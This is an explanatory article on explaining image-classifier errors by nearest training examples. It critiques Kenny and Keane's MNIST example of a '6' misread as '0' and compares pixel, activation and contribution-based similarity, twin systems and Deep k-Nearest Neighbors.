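# Explaining a classifier's mistake by its nearest training examples

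## Classifiers, training labels and explanation by similar examples

Explanation by nearest training examples helps people understand an image classifier's outputs, including its mistakes. It shows them a few of the images used to train the classifier, those most similar to the classified image by some measure. The usual example is a neural network that mistakes a handwritten "6" for a "0". Researchers have worked on the method since the late 1990s, mostly for neural networks, because a network's calculations are too long for anyone to follow number by number.

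A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers collect a training set of labeled examples and adjust the function until its outputs fit the labels well, rather than writing the rules by hand. An example's label is the class recorded for it in the data set. The label is usually the true class, but it can be wrong because people make mistakes when they record data.

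Training adjusts the classifier to lower its average loss over all the examples. The loss on an example is a number that is high when the classifier gives a low score to the recorded class. A wrong label counts as much as a right one, because the training procedure has no other information about which class is correct. Developers then measure the error rate on a test set, which they have kept out of training. The query is the input whose classification somebody wants to explain.

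### From pixels to class scores

The classifier relevant here is a convolutional network, which takes in an image as a grid of brightness values. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Each grid of weights produces a map of where a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, occurs in the image. Later layers do the same to the maps, and pooling layers in between shrink them by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The network then condenses the final maps into a single list of numbers, from which it computes one score per class.

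Each position in the list is a feature, and its value for one input is its activation. The late layer that holds the list is the feature layer (many papers use the term "latent space"). Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 128 numbers marks a point in a space of 128 dimensions. Every image the network processes therefore has a position in that space, nearer to some images than to others.

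In the simplest design, the network computes the scores from the feature layer in one step. For each class, it multiplies every activation by a weight and adds the products, plus a constant. For example, a network might have two features, with activations 3 and 1, and constants of zero. If the weights are 2 and −1 for "0" and 1 and 1 for "6", then "0" scores 5 and "6" scores 4, so the network outputs "0". If the second activation rises from 1 to 2, the scores become 4 and 5, and the output changes to "6". Many networks finish with a softmax, a formula that turns the scores into positive numbers summing to one without changing which is largest.

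The network that classified the "6" as a "0" is a small one of this general type. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) describes a network with three convolutional layers followed by three ordinary layers, the last of them a softmax. It uses the first ordinary layer, which has 128 features, as the feature layer. The network therefore turns an image of 784 pixels into 128 activations, and then into ten scores.

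### The MNIST digits

The images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each digit being a class, that has been a standard test of machine learning for some thirty years. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made it from scans held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how they did it. The institute had released a training set written by some 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by 500 high school students, so programs trained on the employees' digits were tested on the students'. Burges, Cortes and LeCun mixed the two sources to make MNIST's training and test sets alike. They also scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a frame of 28 by 28.

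The dataset has 60,000 training images and, in its standard version, 10,000 test images. When Yadav and Bottou trained a variant of LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, it got 0.82% of the test images wrong, or about 82 digits. On 50,000 further test digits, which the dataset's makers had set aside and Yadav and Bottou recovered, the error rate was 1.08%. The mistakes are few enough for a person to examine one at a time. They are also unevenly spread, because nearly half of the standard test set comes from 48 census employees with very clean handwriting, whose digits, Yadav and Bottou found, add little to the total error.

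MNIST also suits the study of explanations because a reader can judge without any expertise how closely a query resembles its nearest training images, which would not be true of, say, tissue samples. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people can recognise essentially all of MNIST's digits, whereas an earlier set from the US Postal Service contains a fair number that are unrecognisable.

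### The nearest-neighbour rule

It is possible to classify digits without a network at all. The k-nearest-neighbour rule stores the training set and, when a query arrives, finds the k stored examples closest to it and returns the commonest label among them:

$$\hat{y}(q) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i \in N_k(q)} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = c\,]$$

Here q is the query, N_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and y_i is the label of neighbour i. The bracketed term equals 1 if that label is c and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the neighbours labelled c. The rule assigns q to the class with the highest count. Closeness usually means straight-line (Euclidean) distance, though other measures exist.

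Suppose three correctly labelled training examples have two features each. Example A is at (1, 1) with the label "0", example B is at (1, 4) with the label "0", and example C is at (4, 2) with the label "6". The query is at (3, 2), and its true label is "6". Its distance is 1 to C, about 2.24 to A and about 2.83 to B. With k = 1, only C votes, so the rule returns "6". With k = 3, A and B outvote C, so the rule wrongly returns "0".

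Every label in this example is correct. The mistake comes from the choice of k and the small number of stored sixes. This is an extreme case, because with these three examples and k = 3 the rule would answer "0" to every query, but a class with few examples nearby can lose the vote in a large data set too. The neighbours of a misclassified query can therefore have the same wrong class that the program gave even when every label is right, so this match alone doesn't show that a label caused the mistake.

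The nearest-neighbour rule is attractive for explanation because its decision depends only on the k neighbours, their labels and the distance used. In the example above, deleting C changes the answer for k = 1 to "0", because A is then the closest.

### From deciding by cases to explaining by them

Programs that work from stored examples belong to case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe its standard cycle, which goes back to Aamodt and Plaza. The system retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution for the new problem, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains whatever may be useful next time. Retrieval commonly uses the nearest-neighbour search just described. For instance, a system that estimates house prices looks up similar houses and starts from their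 sale prices. It will do better if it gives location more weight than floor space when comparing houses, so much of the skill in building such systems lies in choosing the weights.

A case-based system can explain its output by showing the cases it used. A neural network cannot do this in the same sense, because it scores a new digit using only the weights learned in training, without looking up any of the 60,000 training images. Those images shaped the weights jointly. Anyone who wants to explain the network's output by its nearest training examples therefore has to choose them afterwards, using a rule that is not part of the network's own computation.

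Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself to measure distance, so that two cases count as similar when the model processes them in a similar way. The method applies to both decision trees and neural networks, and they thought it well suited to medicine, where practitioners need to understand what a complex model predicts. Poché and colleagues describe the suggestion for neural networks as comparing the activations of the last hidden layer, which means measuring distance in the feature layer. Distance between raw pixels would not reflect how the network processes the images.

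Many people now know the idea as "explanation by example", the name Zachary Lipton gave it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a widely read essay on what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable. Lipton listed it among the ways to explain a model after the fact and credited it to Caruana and colleagues. His example is a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because the model represents it as similar to certain other tumours. He compared this with a doctor who cites case studies to support a planned treatment.

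Some researchers have tried to remove the gap between deciding and explaining by building the comparison into the network, so that the similar examples take part in the decision. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes a network that classifies a digit as a "3" because it lies close to a prototypical "3" in the latent space. A digit that could be a "4" or a "9" would probably lie close to prototypes of both classes. In 2019, Kenny and Keane judged such models hard to train and less accurate than standard ones.

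### Twin systems

Kenny and Keane left the network unchanged and put a second system beside it, calling the pair a twin system. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), a survey of earlier work, defines the term at length. A twin system runs a neural network and a case-based technique, typically nearest-neighbour search, as separate modules on the same data set. The network makes the prediction and the case-based twin explains it. Some description of what the network has learned, usually a set of feature weights, passes to the neighbour search and guides which cases it retrieves.

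In the house-price example, the network predicts a price and the twin finds houses that are similar on the features the network gives weight to. The user reads the explanation roughly as "this price, because these very similar houses sold for about as much". In the digit experiments, the mapping is a distance measure that weights each feature by its contribution to the predicted class. The twin there performs little more than the first of the four steps in the case-based cycle, since it retrieves cases but does not adapt them.

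The definition excludes the many hybrid programs that use a network to extract features and a nearest-neighbour search to make the prediction. These are pipelines, because the network's output is not what is being explained. It also excludes programs that compare the accuracy of predictions from a network and a case-based module, such as several systems for forecasting sea temperature and oil spills, because they don't use the cases to explain anything. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found only 34 that describe a true twin system, covering 21 distinct systems. The earliest date from 1999, the year of Caruana's paper.

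They also say that the approach succeeds only if the network is reasonably accurate, the extracted weights are faithful to what the network computes, the neighbours do not relate to the query in an overly complicated way, and the user knows the domain well enough to see the relation. Users easily meet the last condition when the images are digits. The faithfulness of the weights is the hard condition, because a person cannot tell from the retrieved images whether it holds.

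### Transparency and justification

Keane and Kenny borrow a distinction from a 2005 review by Sørmo and colleagues. An explanation gives transparency if it describes how the system reached its answer, and justification if it offers grounds for thinking the answer is a good one. An explanation can justify an answer without describing how it was reached. For example, a bank clerk might refuse a loan on a hunch and then find a sound reason in the file. That reason justifies the refusal, but it played no part in the clerk's decision.

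Lipton makes nearly the same distinction, between transparency and what he calls post-hoc explanation, though he adds that it is not absolute. He sees value in post-hoc explanations because they can give useful information about an opaque model without reducing its accuracy, and he notes that people's accounts of their own decisions may be of the same kind. He also warns that developers who tune such explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He therefore says that anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should state what it is meant to achieve and give evidence that it does so.

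In a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, the neighbours that justify the answer also produced it, so the distinction between justifying and causing an answer hardly matters. In a twin system, the neighbours produced the twin's answer, and they help explain the network's answer only to the extent that the mapping between the two is faithful. Even a perfect mapping would show which training images the network places close to the query, but not whether those images caused the output.

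Kenny and Keane accept most of this at the start of their paper, where they call their approach "much closer to justification than transparency". Later, after showing a few retrieved digits and photographs, they write that twin systems potentially provide transparency as well. The first claim is better supported. A few well-matched pictures can make a network's answer look reasonable, but they would look just as convincing to a reader if the network had reached that answer in some other way.

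## A "6" read as a "0", and the argument behind the example

The usual example of a mistake explained by its neighbours is half of a figure in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, which Kenny and Keane presented at the AI conference IJCAI in August 2019. They gave their digit network an MNIST image labelled "6", and the network output "0". The twin, which compares images by their feature contributions, retrieved three zeros as the nearest training images. Kenny and Keane remark that all three resemble a "6", which they think makes the mistake reasonable.

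The other half of the figure shows a "4" that the network read correctly, again with three neighbours. Kenny and Keane add heat maps of the feature that contributed most to the answer, and these highlight the gap across the top of the digit. They also report that the nearest training image from any other class is a "9", where that gap is closed. They describe neither a heat map nor a nearest image from another class for the misread "6".

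Kenny and Keane present all this under the heading "Qualitative Evidence". Their main question was which way of weighting features makes a twin match its network best, and they say they were not assessing how well the retrieved images explain anything to users. The figure shows "some of" the retrieved cases, but they do not say how they chose them, or how many of the network's other mistakes have neighbours that look like the right answer. The example therefore shows that such a mistake can occur, but not how common it is.

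### Zeros, or sixes with the wrong label

The same researchers have retold the example several times, and their descriptions of the three neighbours differ. In the conference paper, the neighbours are zeros that resemble a six. The caption in Keane and Kenny's survey refers to training data that "was labelled as '0' but looks like '6'", which leaves open what the digits really are. Keane and Kenny (2019), in a short overview titled *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, use both descriptions, repeating the wording about labels in the caption but referring in the main text to zeros "that look very like cursive '6s'".

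An image that is labelled "0" but looks like a "6" is not necessarily mislabelled. If somebody wrote a zero in a cursive hand, with a closing stroke that curls inward so the digit could pass for a six, "0" is still the correct label and the image is ambiguous. The image is mislabelled only if the writer meant a six and the data set records a zero. The phrase "labelled as '0' but looks like '6'" fits both cases, so a reader can confuse them without noticing.

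How to repair the network depends on what the three neighbours are. If they are really sixes, the obvious step is to relabel them "6" and retrain the network. If they are cursive zeros, relabelling them would introduce three errors into the data and make the network more likely to misread the next cursive zero. It might then be better to collect more sixes written like the query, or to accept that a few digits are hard for anyone to tell apart.

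The three neighbours seem more likely to be cursive zeros than mislabelled images, since both the conference paper and the main text of the overview call them zeros outright. However, *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018) reports individual mislabelled images in MNIST, found with the help of a network that misclassified only 0.7% of the data. Any given image could therefore have a wrong label, but this finding does not show whether these three do.

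The accounts also differ on whether the training examples caused the mistake. The conference paper claims only that the resemblance makes the mistake reasonable. According to the overview's caption, the network misclassifies the query "because" it learned from data of this kind, and the survey's caption makes the same link with "so". In a later user study, *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) write in the caption of a similar figure that the neighbours "influenced the classification made". The survey and the overview both date from May 2019, three months before the conference, so the causal version did not develop over years of retelling.

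### A "6" read as a "1"

A second version of the example appeared a year later in Kenny and Keane's *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020). The paper mainly covers explanations that show an altered version of the query, and it includes a nearest neighbour for completeness. In its figure, the network labels a "6" as a "1", and the explanation is a single neighbour in latent space "classed as '1'". The "6" is one of 41 MNIST images that the network misclassified.

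"Classed" could refer to the recorded label or to the network's own output. The distinction matters in the same paper, because Kenny and Keane group the training images by the network's predictions and ignore the labels. They do this to model what the network has learned, whether or not it is correct. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, reuse the figure and call the neighbour an image of a "1". They write that this neighbour "explains why the DL [deep learning network] misclassified".

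This version shows only that the network placed the query near a "1" and then classified it as a "1". It doesn't claim that the neighbour looks like a six or has a misleading label. The result is somewhat useful because it suggests that the error had already occurred by the feature layer, not in the final scoring. But it doesn't explain why the network placed a six there, and if the neighbour is an ordinary "1", its label is correct and unremarkable. The 2021 claim that the neighbour explains the mistake is therefore as strong as the claim made for the "0", but has less support.

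### The argument in four premises

None of these papers sets out its reasoning step by step. To get from three pictures to an explanation of the mistake, though, a reader needs something like the following (the fourth premise is strictly speaking the conclusion):

1. The images shown are the training images that the network treats as most like the query.
2. Their labels mislead, because they read "0" and the images look like sixes.
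3. With other labels, the network would have answered differently.
4. So the labels explain the mistake, and the mistake was reasonable.

#### Premise 1: the network treats these images as most like the query

There is fairly good published evidence that the search closely tracks the network's answers. On MNIST, the twin gave the same class as the network for 99.99% of test images when it searched by contributions, and for 99.62% when it searched by plain activations. Before measuring this, Kenny and Keane removed from the twin's stored examples the training images that the network misclassified. They report lower agreement without that step.

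It is less clear that these three images are the nearest in any sense relevant to how the network classifies. Two search methods that match the network's class on every test image can retrieve different examples of that class and still have the same agreement figures.

#### Premise 2: the labels mislead

This premise has two parts, the neighbours' labels and their appearance, and the labels are less informative than they seem. Keane and colleagues note that searching by contributions finds neighbours that the network assigns to the same class as the query, so a query classified as "0" gets neighbours classified as "0". The network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so nearly all of those neighbours will also be labelled "0". Kenny and Keane don't say whether the search behind the figure left out misclassified training images, as the agreement tests did, but if it did, every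 neighbour must be labelled "0". Either way, three labels of "0" would probably have appeared next to this query whatever had caused the mistake.

The real finding here is that the three neighbours resemble a six. They could easily have been round, plain zeros, and the example would then have failed. But the authors judged the resemblance by eye. They report no test in which other people named the three digits without seeing the labels, and no measurement of likeness. A rough measurement would be easy to make. When Ford and Keane prepared the images for their study, they used a standard index of structural similarity to compare each test image, and each of its neighbours, with the average image of its class. The same index could show whether the three neighbours are closer to the average "0" or the average "6".

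The example also has a fourth label, the query's own. The overview calls the network's answer an apparently "egregious error" because the recorded class is "6". *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) collects misclassified MNIST test images and suggests that a person would sooner blame their recorded labels than the network. Two of them are labelled "6", and the network read one of those as a "5". If the query in Kenny and Keane's figure were a digit of this sort, perhaps a zero with a long tail, there would be no mistake to explain, and a good search should return three similar zeros. Nothing published suggests that this is so. But the case for the neighbours depends on their looking very much like the query, and the more they do, the more the query's label needs checking too.

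#### Premise 3: other labels would have changed the answer

The published example provides almost no evidence for the premise, because it involves one network and one set of labels, and the premise is about another network that nobody trained. The words "because" and "consequently" in the overview's caption state the premise but are not evidence for it. Thousands of other zeros and sixes also shaped the network's weights, so it might well have output "0" without these three neighbours.

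The later user study hints that labels only partly explain such mistakes. Ford and Keane's network was about 96% accurate, and they used multiple runs to collect enough mistakes for their materials. Extra runs would not have helped if every run made the same mistakes. Ford and Keane do not say what varied between runs, but networks normally start from random weights, so two networks trained on identical labels can disagree about a difficult digit. If one run classifies the query as "0" and another as "6", the labels cannot fully explain the mistake.

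The 2020 paper is about counterfactuals, but it does not fill this gap. In one of its examples, the network reads an "8" as a "3", and the method produces a changed image, with a stroke that makes the "8" plainer, which the network would classify correctly. This shows how the image would have to differ while the labels and weights stay the same. Premise 3 requires an experiment that keeps the image the same and changes the labels, which means training the network again.

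#### Premise 4: the labels explain the mistake, and it was reasonable

Either of these two conclusions could be true without the other. A mistake can be reasonable, meaning that a careful person might also make it, even if the labels of a few neighbours had no effect on it. Wrong labels can also cause an unreasonable mistake, for example if a batch of legible sixes were labelled as zeros in the training set.

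According to the overview, the network's answer was reasonable "on the basis of its experience", because it had been trained on zeros that look like cursive sixes. But it had also been trained on thousands of sixes, some of them presumably cursive, and the figure includes none of them. Whether "0" was a sensible answer depends on both groups. The query was hard to classify if the nearest training image labelled "6" looks no more like it than the three zeros do. But if dozens of sixes look far more like it, the network did badly with the examples it had, and the three zeros make it look better than it was. Kenny and Keane gave this sort of comparison for the correctly read "4", naming a "9" as the nearest image from another class, but it would have been more useful for the "6".

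*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with 349 people, who judged misclassifications to be more correct when they saw the nearest training examples as an explanation. This is evidence about how the explanations affect viewers, and the result would be the same even if premise 3 were false.

### Whether anyone checked the labels

No one seems to have published an audit of the three neighbours' labels, or the results of retraining the network without those neighbours or with their labels changed. The conference paper, the survey, the overview, and the 2020 and 2021 papers with the "6" read as a "1" report neither. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021), a journal article, uses the method in user studies of how explanations and error rates affect people. *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example*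 (2022), a University College Dublin doctoral thesis on the same line of work, lists four main results in its abstract, none of which is a check on labels. They concern the fidelity of twin systems, a way of explaining parts of an image, users' reactions, and alternatives to nearest neighbours.

This is a minor criticism of the figure, which Kenny and Keane offered as an illustration in a paper about feature weights. The captions that say "because" are harder to defend, since the missing work would be easy to do. A few people could read the audit's three images in a minute, the network is small enough to train many times, and Kenny and Keane have made their code public.

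## What "nearest" means inside a network

Premise 1, that the network treats the three zeros as most like the query, makes sense only given a distance between images. The network scores each image without comparing it to others, so whoever builds the explanation must define the distance by choosing which numbers represent an image and how to compare two lists of them. Researchers have mostly used the pixels, the activations in the feature layer, or the contributions of those activations to a class score. For a digit that the network misclassifies, these choices can produce different neighbours with different labels.

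### Pixels and activations

The straight-line distance between two images, with values a_i and b_i, is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

For pixel distance, the sum runs over all 784 brightness values, so it measures how much the ink overlaps, which is only loosely related to shape. Suppose an image contains a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, with brightness 1 on a background of 0. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, 40 pixels change, and the new image is √40, or about 6.3, from the original. A blank image is only √20, or about 4.5, from the original, so it counts as the closer match. MNIST strokes are thicker and the digits are centred, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

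A worse fault of pixel distance, for explaining a network, is that it ignores the network. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tests for this by ranking the training examples by their similarity to a query twice, once with the trained network and once with a network with random weights. If a measure reflects what the network has learned, the two rankings should be nearly unrelated. With pixel distance they are identical. Straight-line distance between activations in the last hidden layer passed the test. Distance over all the hidden layers joined together failed, because its two rankings had a correlation above 0.7 on MNIST, which means much of the ranking did not depend on what the network had learned.

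This test is easy to pass, and activations had more mixed results on two further tests by Hanawa and colleagues. They checked how often the most similar training example belonged to the class the model predicted for the query. Averaged over their image, text and tabular data, the rate was 88% when similarity was measured on activations in the last hidden layer and 62% when it was measured on the raw inputs.

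They then merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained models on these, and checked whether the nearest neighbour of a correctly classified query came from the same original class. It did 63% of the time using the last hidden layer and 64% using the raw inputs, a negligible difference given how much the results varied. The last layer groups examples that get the same answer well, but on this evidence it is no better than the raw input for finding examples that are alike in finer ways. The explanation of the misread "6" relies on one of these finer likenesses, a zero written like a six.

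### From activations to contributions

An activation records how strongly a feature is present in an image. It does not show whether any class score depends on that feature, so a feature with a weight of zero for every class can still push two images apart. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane deal with this by comparing contributions. They call the method COLE, for Contributions Oriented Local Explanations. If the class scores come straight from the feature layer, the contribution of feature i is

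$$c_i = x_i \cdot w_i$$

where x_i is the activation and w_i is the weight that connects the feature to the predicted class. The contributions add up to the score of that class, apart from the constant.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on a training image and note the class it predicts.
2. Calculate each feature's contribution to the score of that class, and store the list.
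3. Repeat this for all the other training images, and then for the query, using in each case the class that the network predicts for that image.
4. Run an ordinary nearest-neighbour search on the lists of contributions.

The simple product does not work for the digit network, which has two more layers between the feature layer and the output. Kenny and Keane therefore estimate the contributions with DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017. DeepLIFT compares the network's output for an image with its output for a reference, here a feature layer of all zeros, and divides the difference among the features.

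Suppose a unit in the next layer doubles the first feature, subtracts four times the second, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. For activations 3 and 1, the result is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. For the reference it is −1, so the unit outputs 0. Compared with the reference, the features raise the unit's input by 2 but its output by only 1. DeepLIFT, in its basic form, therefore halves the terms 6 and −4, crediting the first feature with 3 and the second with −2, which add up to the change in output. It applies the same rule layer by layer, from the class score back to the features.

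Contributions estimated this way would differ under another method. Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether such methods capture a deep network's internal process at all. They also consider it unclear whether any one definition of similarity is better than the others.

### Two training images compared

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a network has two features, no constant terms, and weights of (2.0, 0.2) for class "0" and (1.0, 1.6) for class "6". The query is a true "6" with activations (3.0, 1.8). Its score for "0" is 3.0 × 2.0 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 6.36, and its score for "6" is 3.0 × 1.0 + 1.8 × 1.6 = 5.88, so the network wrongly outputs "0". The training set has two correctly labelled images, A (a "0") and B (a "6"), and the network classifies both correctly.

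| Image | Network's output | Activations | Distance to query | Contributions to the output class | Distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | "0" | (3.0, 1.8) | – | (6.00, 0.36) | – |
| A | "0" | (3.0, 0.5) | 1.30 | (6.00, 0.10) | 0.26 |
| B | "6" | (2.6, 2.2) | 0.57 | (2.60, 3.52) | 4.64 |

The nearest training image by activations is the six. A reader would probably conclude that the network places the query among sixes and that the final scoring puts "0" only slightly ahead. With the same network and labels, the nearest image by contributions is the zero, and the mistake looks like a natural result of the query's likeness to zeros.

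The reversal has two causes. The second feature has a weight of only 0.2 for "0", so A's low value on that feature hardly matters once the search compares contributions. The larger effect comes from scoring each image for its own predicted class. If the search scored B for "0", like the query, B's contributions would be (5.20, 0.44) and its distance would be only 0.80 instead of 4.64.

Scoring each image for its own class can also reverse the order, independently of the weights. Suppose B lay a little closer to the query, at (2.9, 2.1), where the network would still classify it as "6". If the search scored every image for "0", B would be 0.21 from the query and A 0.26, so B, the six, would come first. Scoring B for "6" instead raises its distance to 4.31, so A, the zero, comes first.

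Contributions do have an advantage over activations, though, because they do not depend on the scale of each feature. If the example's first feature becomes ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller, the class scores, the contributions and the distances between contributions all stay the same. But the activation distances change to 1.30 for A and 4.02 for B, so the zero is now nearest. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different neighbours by activations, although a factor of ten is extreme.

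### What the agreement figures measure

Kenny and Keane compared the two searches on three image sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The last row of the table uses features from a large network trained beforehand on other photographs.

| Data set | Features | Agreement by activations | Agreement by contributions |
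|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 128 | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained network | 1,000 | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |

Searching by contributions matched the network's class more often than searching by activations in every comparison, and the gap was much larger for photographs than for digits. On CIFAR-10 with 128 features, the activation search gave a different class from the network for about 19% of test images, while the contribution search did so for 0.3%.

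All these tests used k = 1, so the twin's answer was the label of the nearest neighbour. On 10,000 MNIST test images, an agreement of 0.9999 allows about one exception. So for almost every digit the network misread, the nearest neighbour, measured by contributions, was labelled with the same wrong class, whatever had caused the mistake. This confirms that a row of "0" labels is not independent evidence about the error.

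Tests on tabular data in the same paper suggest that scoring each image for its own class is partly responsible. Networks that choose between several classes with a softmax have one output per class, so the search can score each example using the output for its own class. COLE with DeepLIFT reached an agreement of 1.000 on all three data sets of this kind. It reached 0.967 to 0.991 on the four data sets where the network had a single yes-or-no output, so that every example was scored with the same output. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in the softmax layer help separate the classes. The data sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

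Keane and colleagues see the shared class as a strength. They argue that a search mimics the network better when it finds neighbours with the same predicted class, and that this is evidence that the twin has captured how the network classifies. Their argument has some merit, because a twin that predicted "6" would be explaining an answer the network never gave. Poché and colleagues also warn that users become confused when a similar example has a different prediction from the query.

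Hanawa and colleagues go further and make the shared class a minimal requirement, since an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" makes no sense. They list it as a requirement for plausibility, meaning that users find the explanation convincing, and use the test with random weights for faithfulness to the model. The rule compares the neighbour's label with the network's output, even when that output is wrong. If the network misreads a "6" as a "0", the search passes only if it returns an image labelled "0".

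Fidelity to the network's answers is a reasonable aim, but it is much weaker than fidelity to how the network reached them. A twin that looked up the network's output and returned three random training images with that label would agree with the network every time, even though its neighbours would be related to the query only by class. COLE is far better because it also compares which features produced the score. The agreement figures cannot measure how much better, since the random twin would score higher on agreement.

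Hanawa and colleagues found a related effect in the measure that did best in their tests. It compares gradients, the directions in which training would adjust the weights to fit each example better, and its top match had the predicted class 99.6% of the time. They show that, for a simple model, this similarity is the product of two factors, one comparing the inputs and the other comparing the model's errors on the two examples. The second factor is never negative when both examples have the same class. Used alone, it did about as well as chance at finding neighbours from the same original class within a merged class. Much of a measure's class agreement can therefore come from a term that doesn't capture finer similarity.

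### When contribution neighbours hide the doubt

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, compare images by a different kind of contribution, calculated to reduce double counting where features overlap. They searched 100,000 training images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, for the eight nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 other images. On average, 71.3% of the neighbours were in the matching class when they compared images by contributions, and 65.4% when they compared them by activations.

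It is not quite clear whether neighbours had to match the predicted class or the true one. Caicedo and colleagues' formula counts neighbours with the predicted class. But they attribute the lower average to misclassified images having neighbours from the wrong class, which would lower it only if they counted neighbours with the true class. The second reading fits the numbers fairly well. They report about 76% accuracy for a network of this type on TinyImageNet, so if nearly all neighbours shared the predicted class, roughly 76% would share the true one.

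Caicedo and colleagues' most useful example is a picket fence that the network classified as a space heater with 90% confidence. The four nearest neighbours by contributions were all space heaters, with grids that look rather like fence slats. Someone who saw only these would find the mistake understandable and might stop there. But the neighbours by activations included two picket fences, which shows that the network had placed the image near correctly labelled examples of its true class and still misclassified it. They chose cases like this one because the activation neighbours were mixed, so the example does not show how often searching by activations helps. Still, they recommend using contribution neighbours together with other signals, such as activation neighbours.

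The same check would be useful for the misread "6". A network that misreads 1% of 10,000 digits makes 100 mistakes. At an agreement of 0.9962, the activation search disagrees with the network on about 38 digits. These could all be among the 100 mistakes, in which case the search would disagree with the network on more than a third of the digits that need explaining, despite almost perfect agreement overall. Kenny and Keane do not report agreement separately for the misclassified digits.

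### The training images left out of the test

Kenny and Keane measured agreement after removing from the training set the images that the network misclassified, which they call outliers. They wanted the plain search to follow the network's class boundaries as closely as possible, so that any remaining disagreement would reflect how the features were weighted. Keeping the outliers lowered agreement but hardly changed the order of the methods, so the comparison between activations and contributions looks sound. The absolute figures, such as 0.9999, apply only to the reduced set, and Kenny and Keane do not say how much lower they were with the outliers included.

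This removal is sensible for ranking methods, but it could hide a good deal from someone trying to explain a mistake. In the worked example, add a training image C with activations (3.1, 1.8). C is a six correctly labelled "6", but the network scores it 6.56 for "0" and 5.98 for "6", so it misreads C just as it misreads the query. C's contributions are (6.20, 0.36), only 0.20 from the query's, so C is the nearest neighbour, ahead of A. A reader who saw C would learn that the network was trained on a correctly labelled six of this kind and still misread it, which suggests that the labels were not the problem. After the removal, the reader sees A, labelled "0", and may well blame the labels.

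The removal also treats wrong labels unevenly. Suppose the training set contains a six labeled "0". If the network outputs "0" for it, the output matches the label and the image stays. If the network outputs "6", which is the better answer, the image counts as misclassified and is removed. The search therefore can't return a mislabeled image unless the network reproduces its wrong label, although the removed images could still have affected the weights during training.

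MNIST networks misread few of their training images, but those few are the most likely to resemble a misread query in the way that matters. An explanation meant for people could keep them and print both the recorded label and the network's own output under each neighbour.

### Following the labels from layer to layer

A search in one layer shows which training examples are near the query there, but not how its neighbours change from layer to layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) therefore searches every layer of a network already trained in the usual way. In each layer, the method finds the k training images whose activations are closest in direction to the query's. Then, for each candidate class, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. A low count means that the training data support that class.

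To judge whether a count is low, the method compares it with the counts for a calibration set, a group of labelled images kept out of training. It calculates each calibration image's count using the image's recorded label. The support for a candidate class is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the query's count for that class. The method outputs the class with the most support. It reports that support as the answer's credibility, and 1 minus the runner-up's support as its confidence.

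Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75 and 750 calibration images for MNIST. Suppose the network has four layers, and 60, 50, 20 and 2 of the 75 neighbours in successive layers are labelled "6", while the rest are labelled "0". Then 132 neighbours count against "0" and 168 count against "6". If 15 of the 750 calibration images have counts of 132 or more, and 9 have counts of 168 or more, "0" has a support of 2% and "6" has 1.2%. The answer is "0", with a confidence of 98.8% and a credibility of 2%. The high confidence means that every other class has little support, and the low credibility means that "0" has little support too.

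Comparing neighbours across layers is more informative about a mistake than looking at three neighbours from a late layer. In the invented example, the early layers place the query among sixes and the later layers move it to the zeros, so the later layers are the place to look for the error. If the neighbours were zeros from the first layer onward, the query would probably resemble zeros in fairly simple ways too. The nearest images by pixels can already belong to the wrong class, in which case no layer has moved the query away from its own class. Papernot and McDaniel's argument that some layer must be responsible for any mistake, because the input starts out in the correct class, therefore seems too strong.

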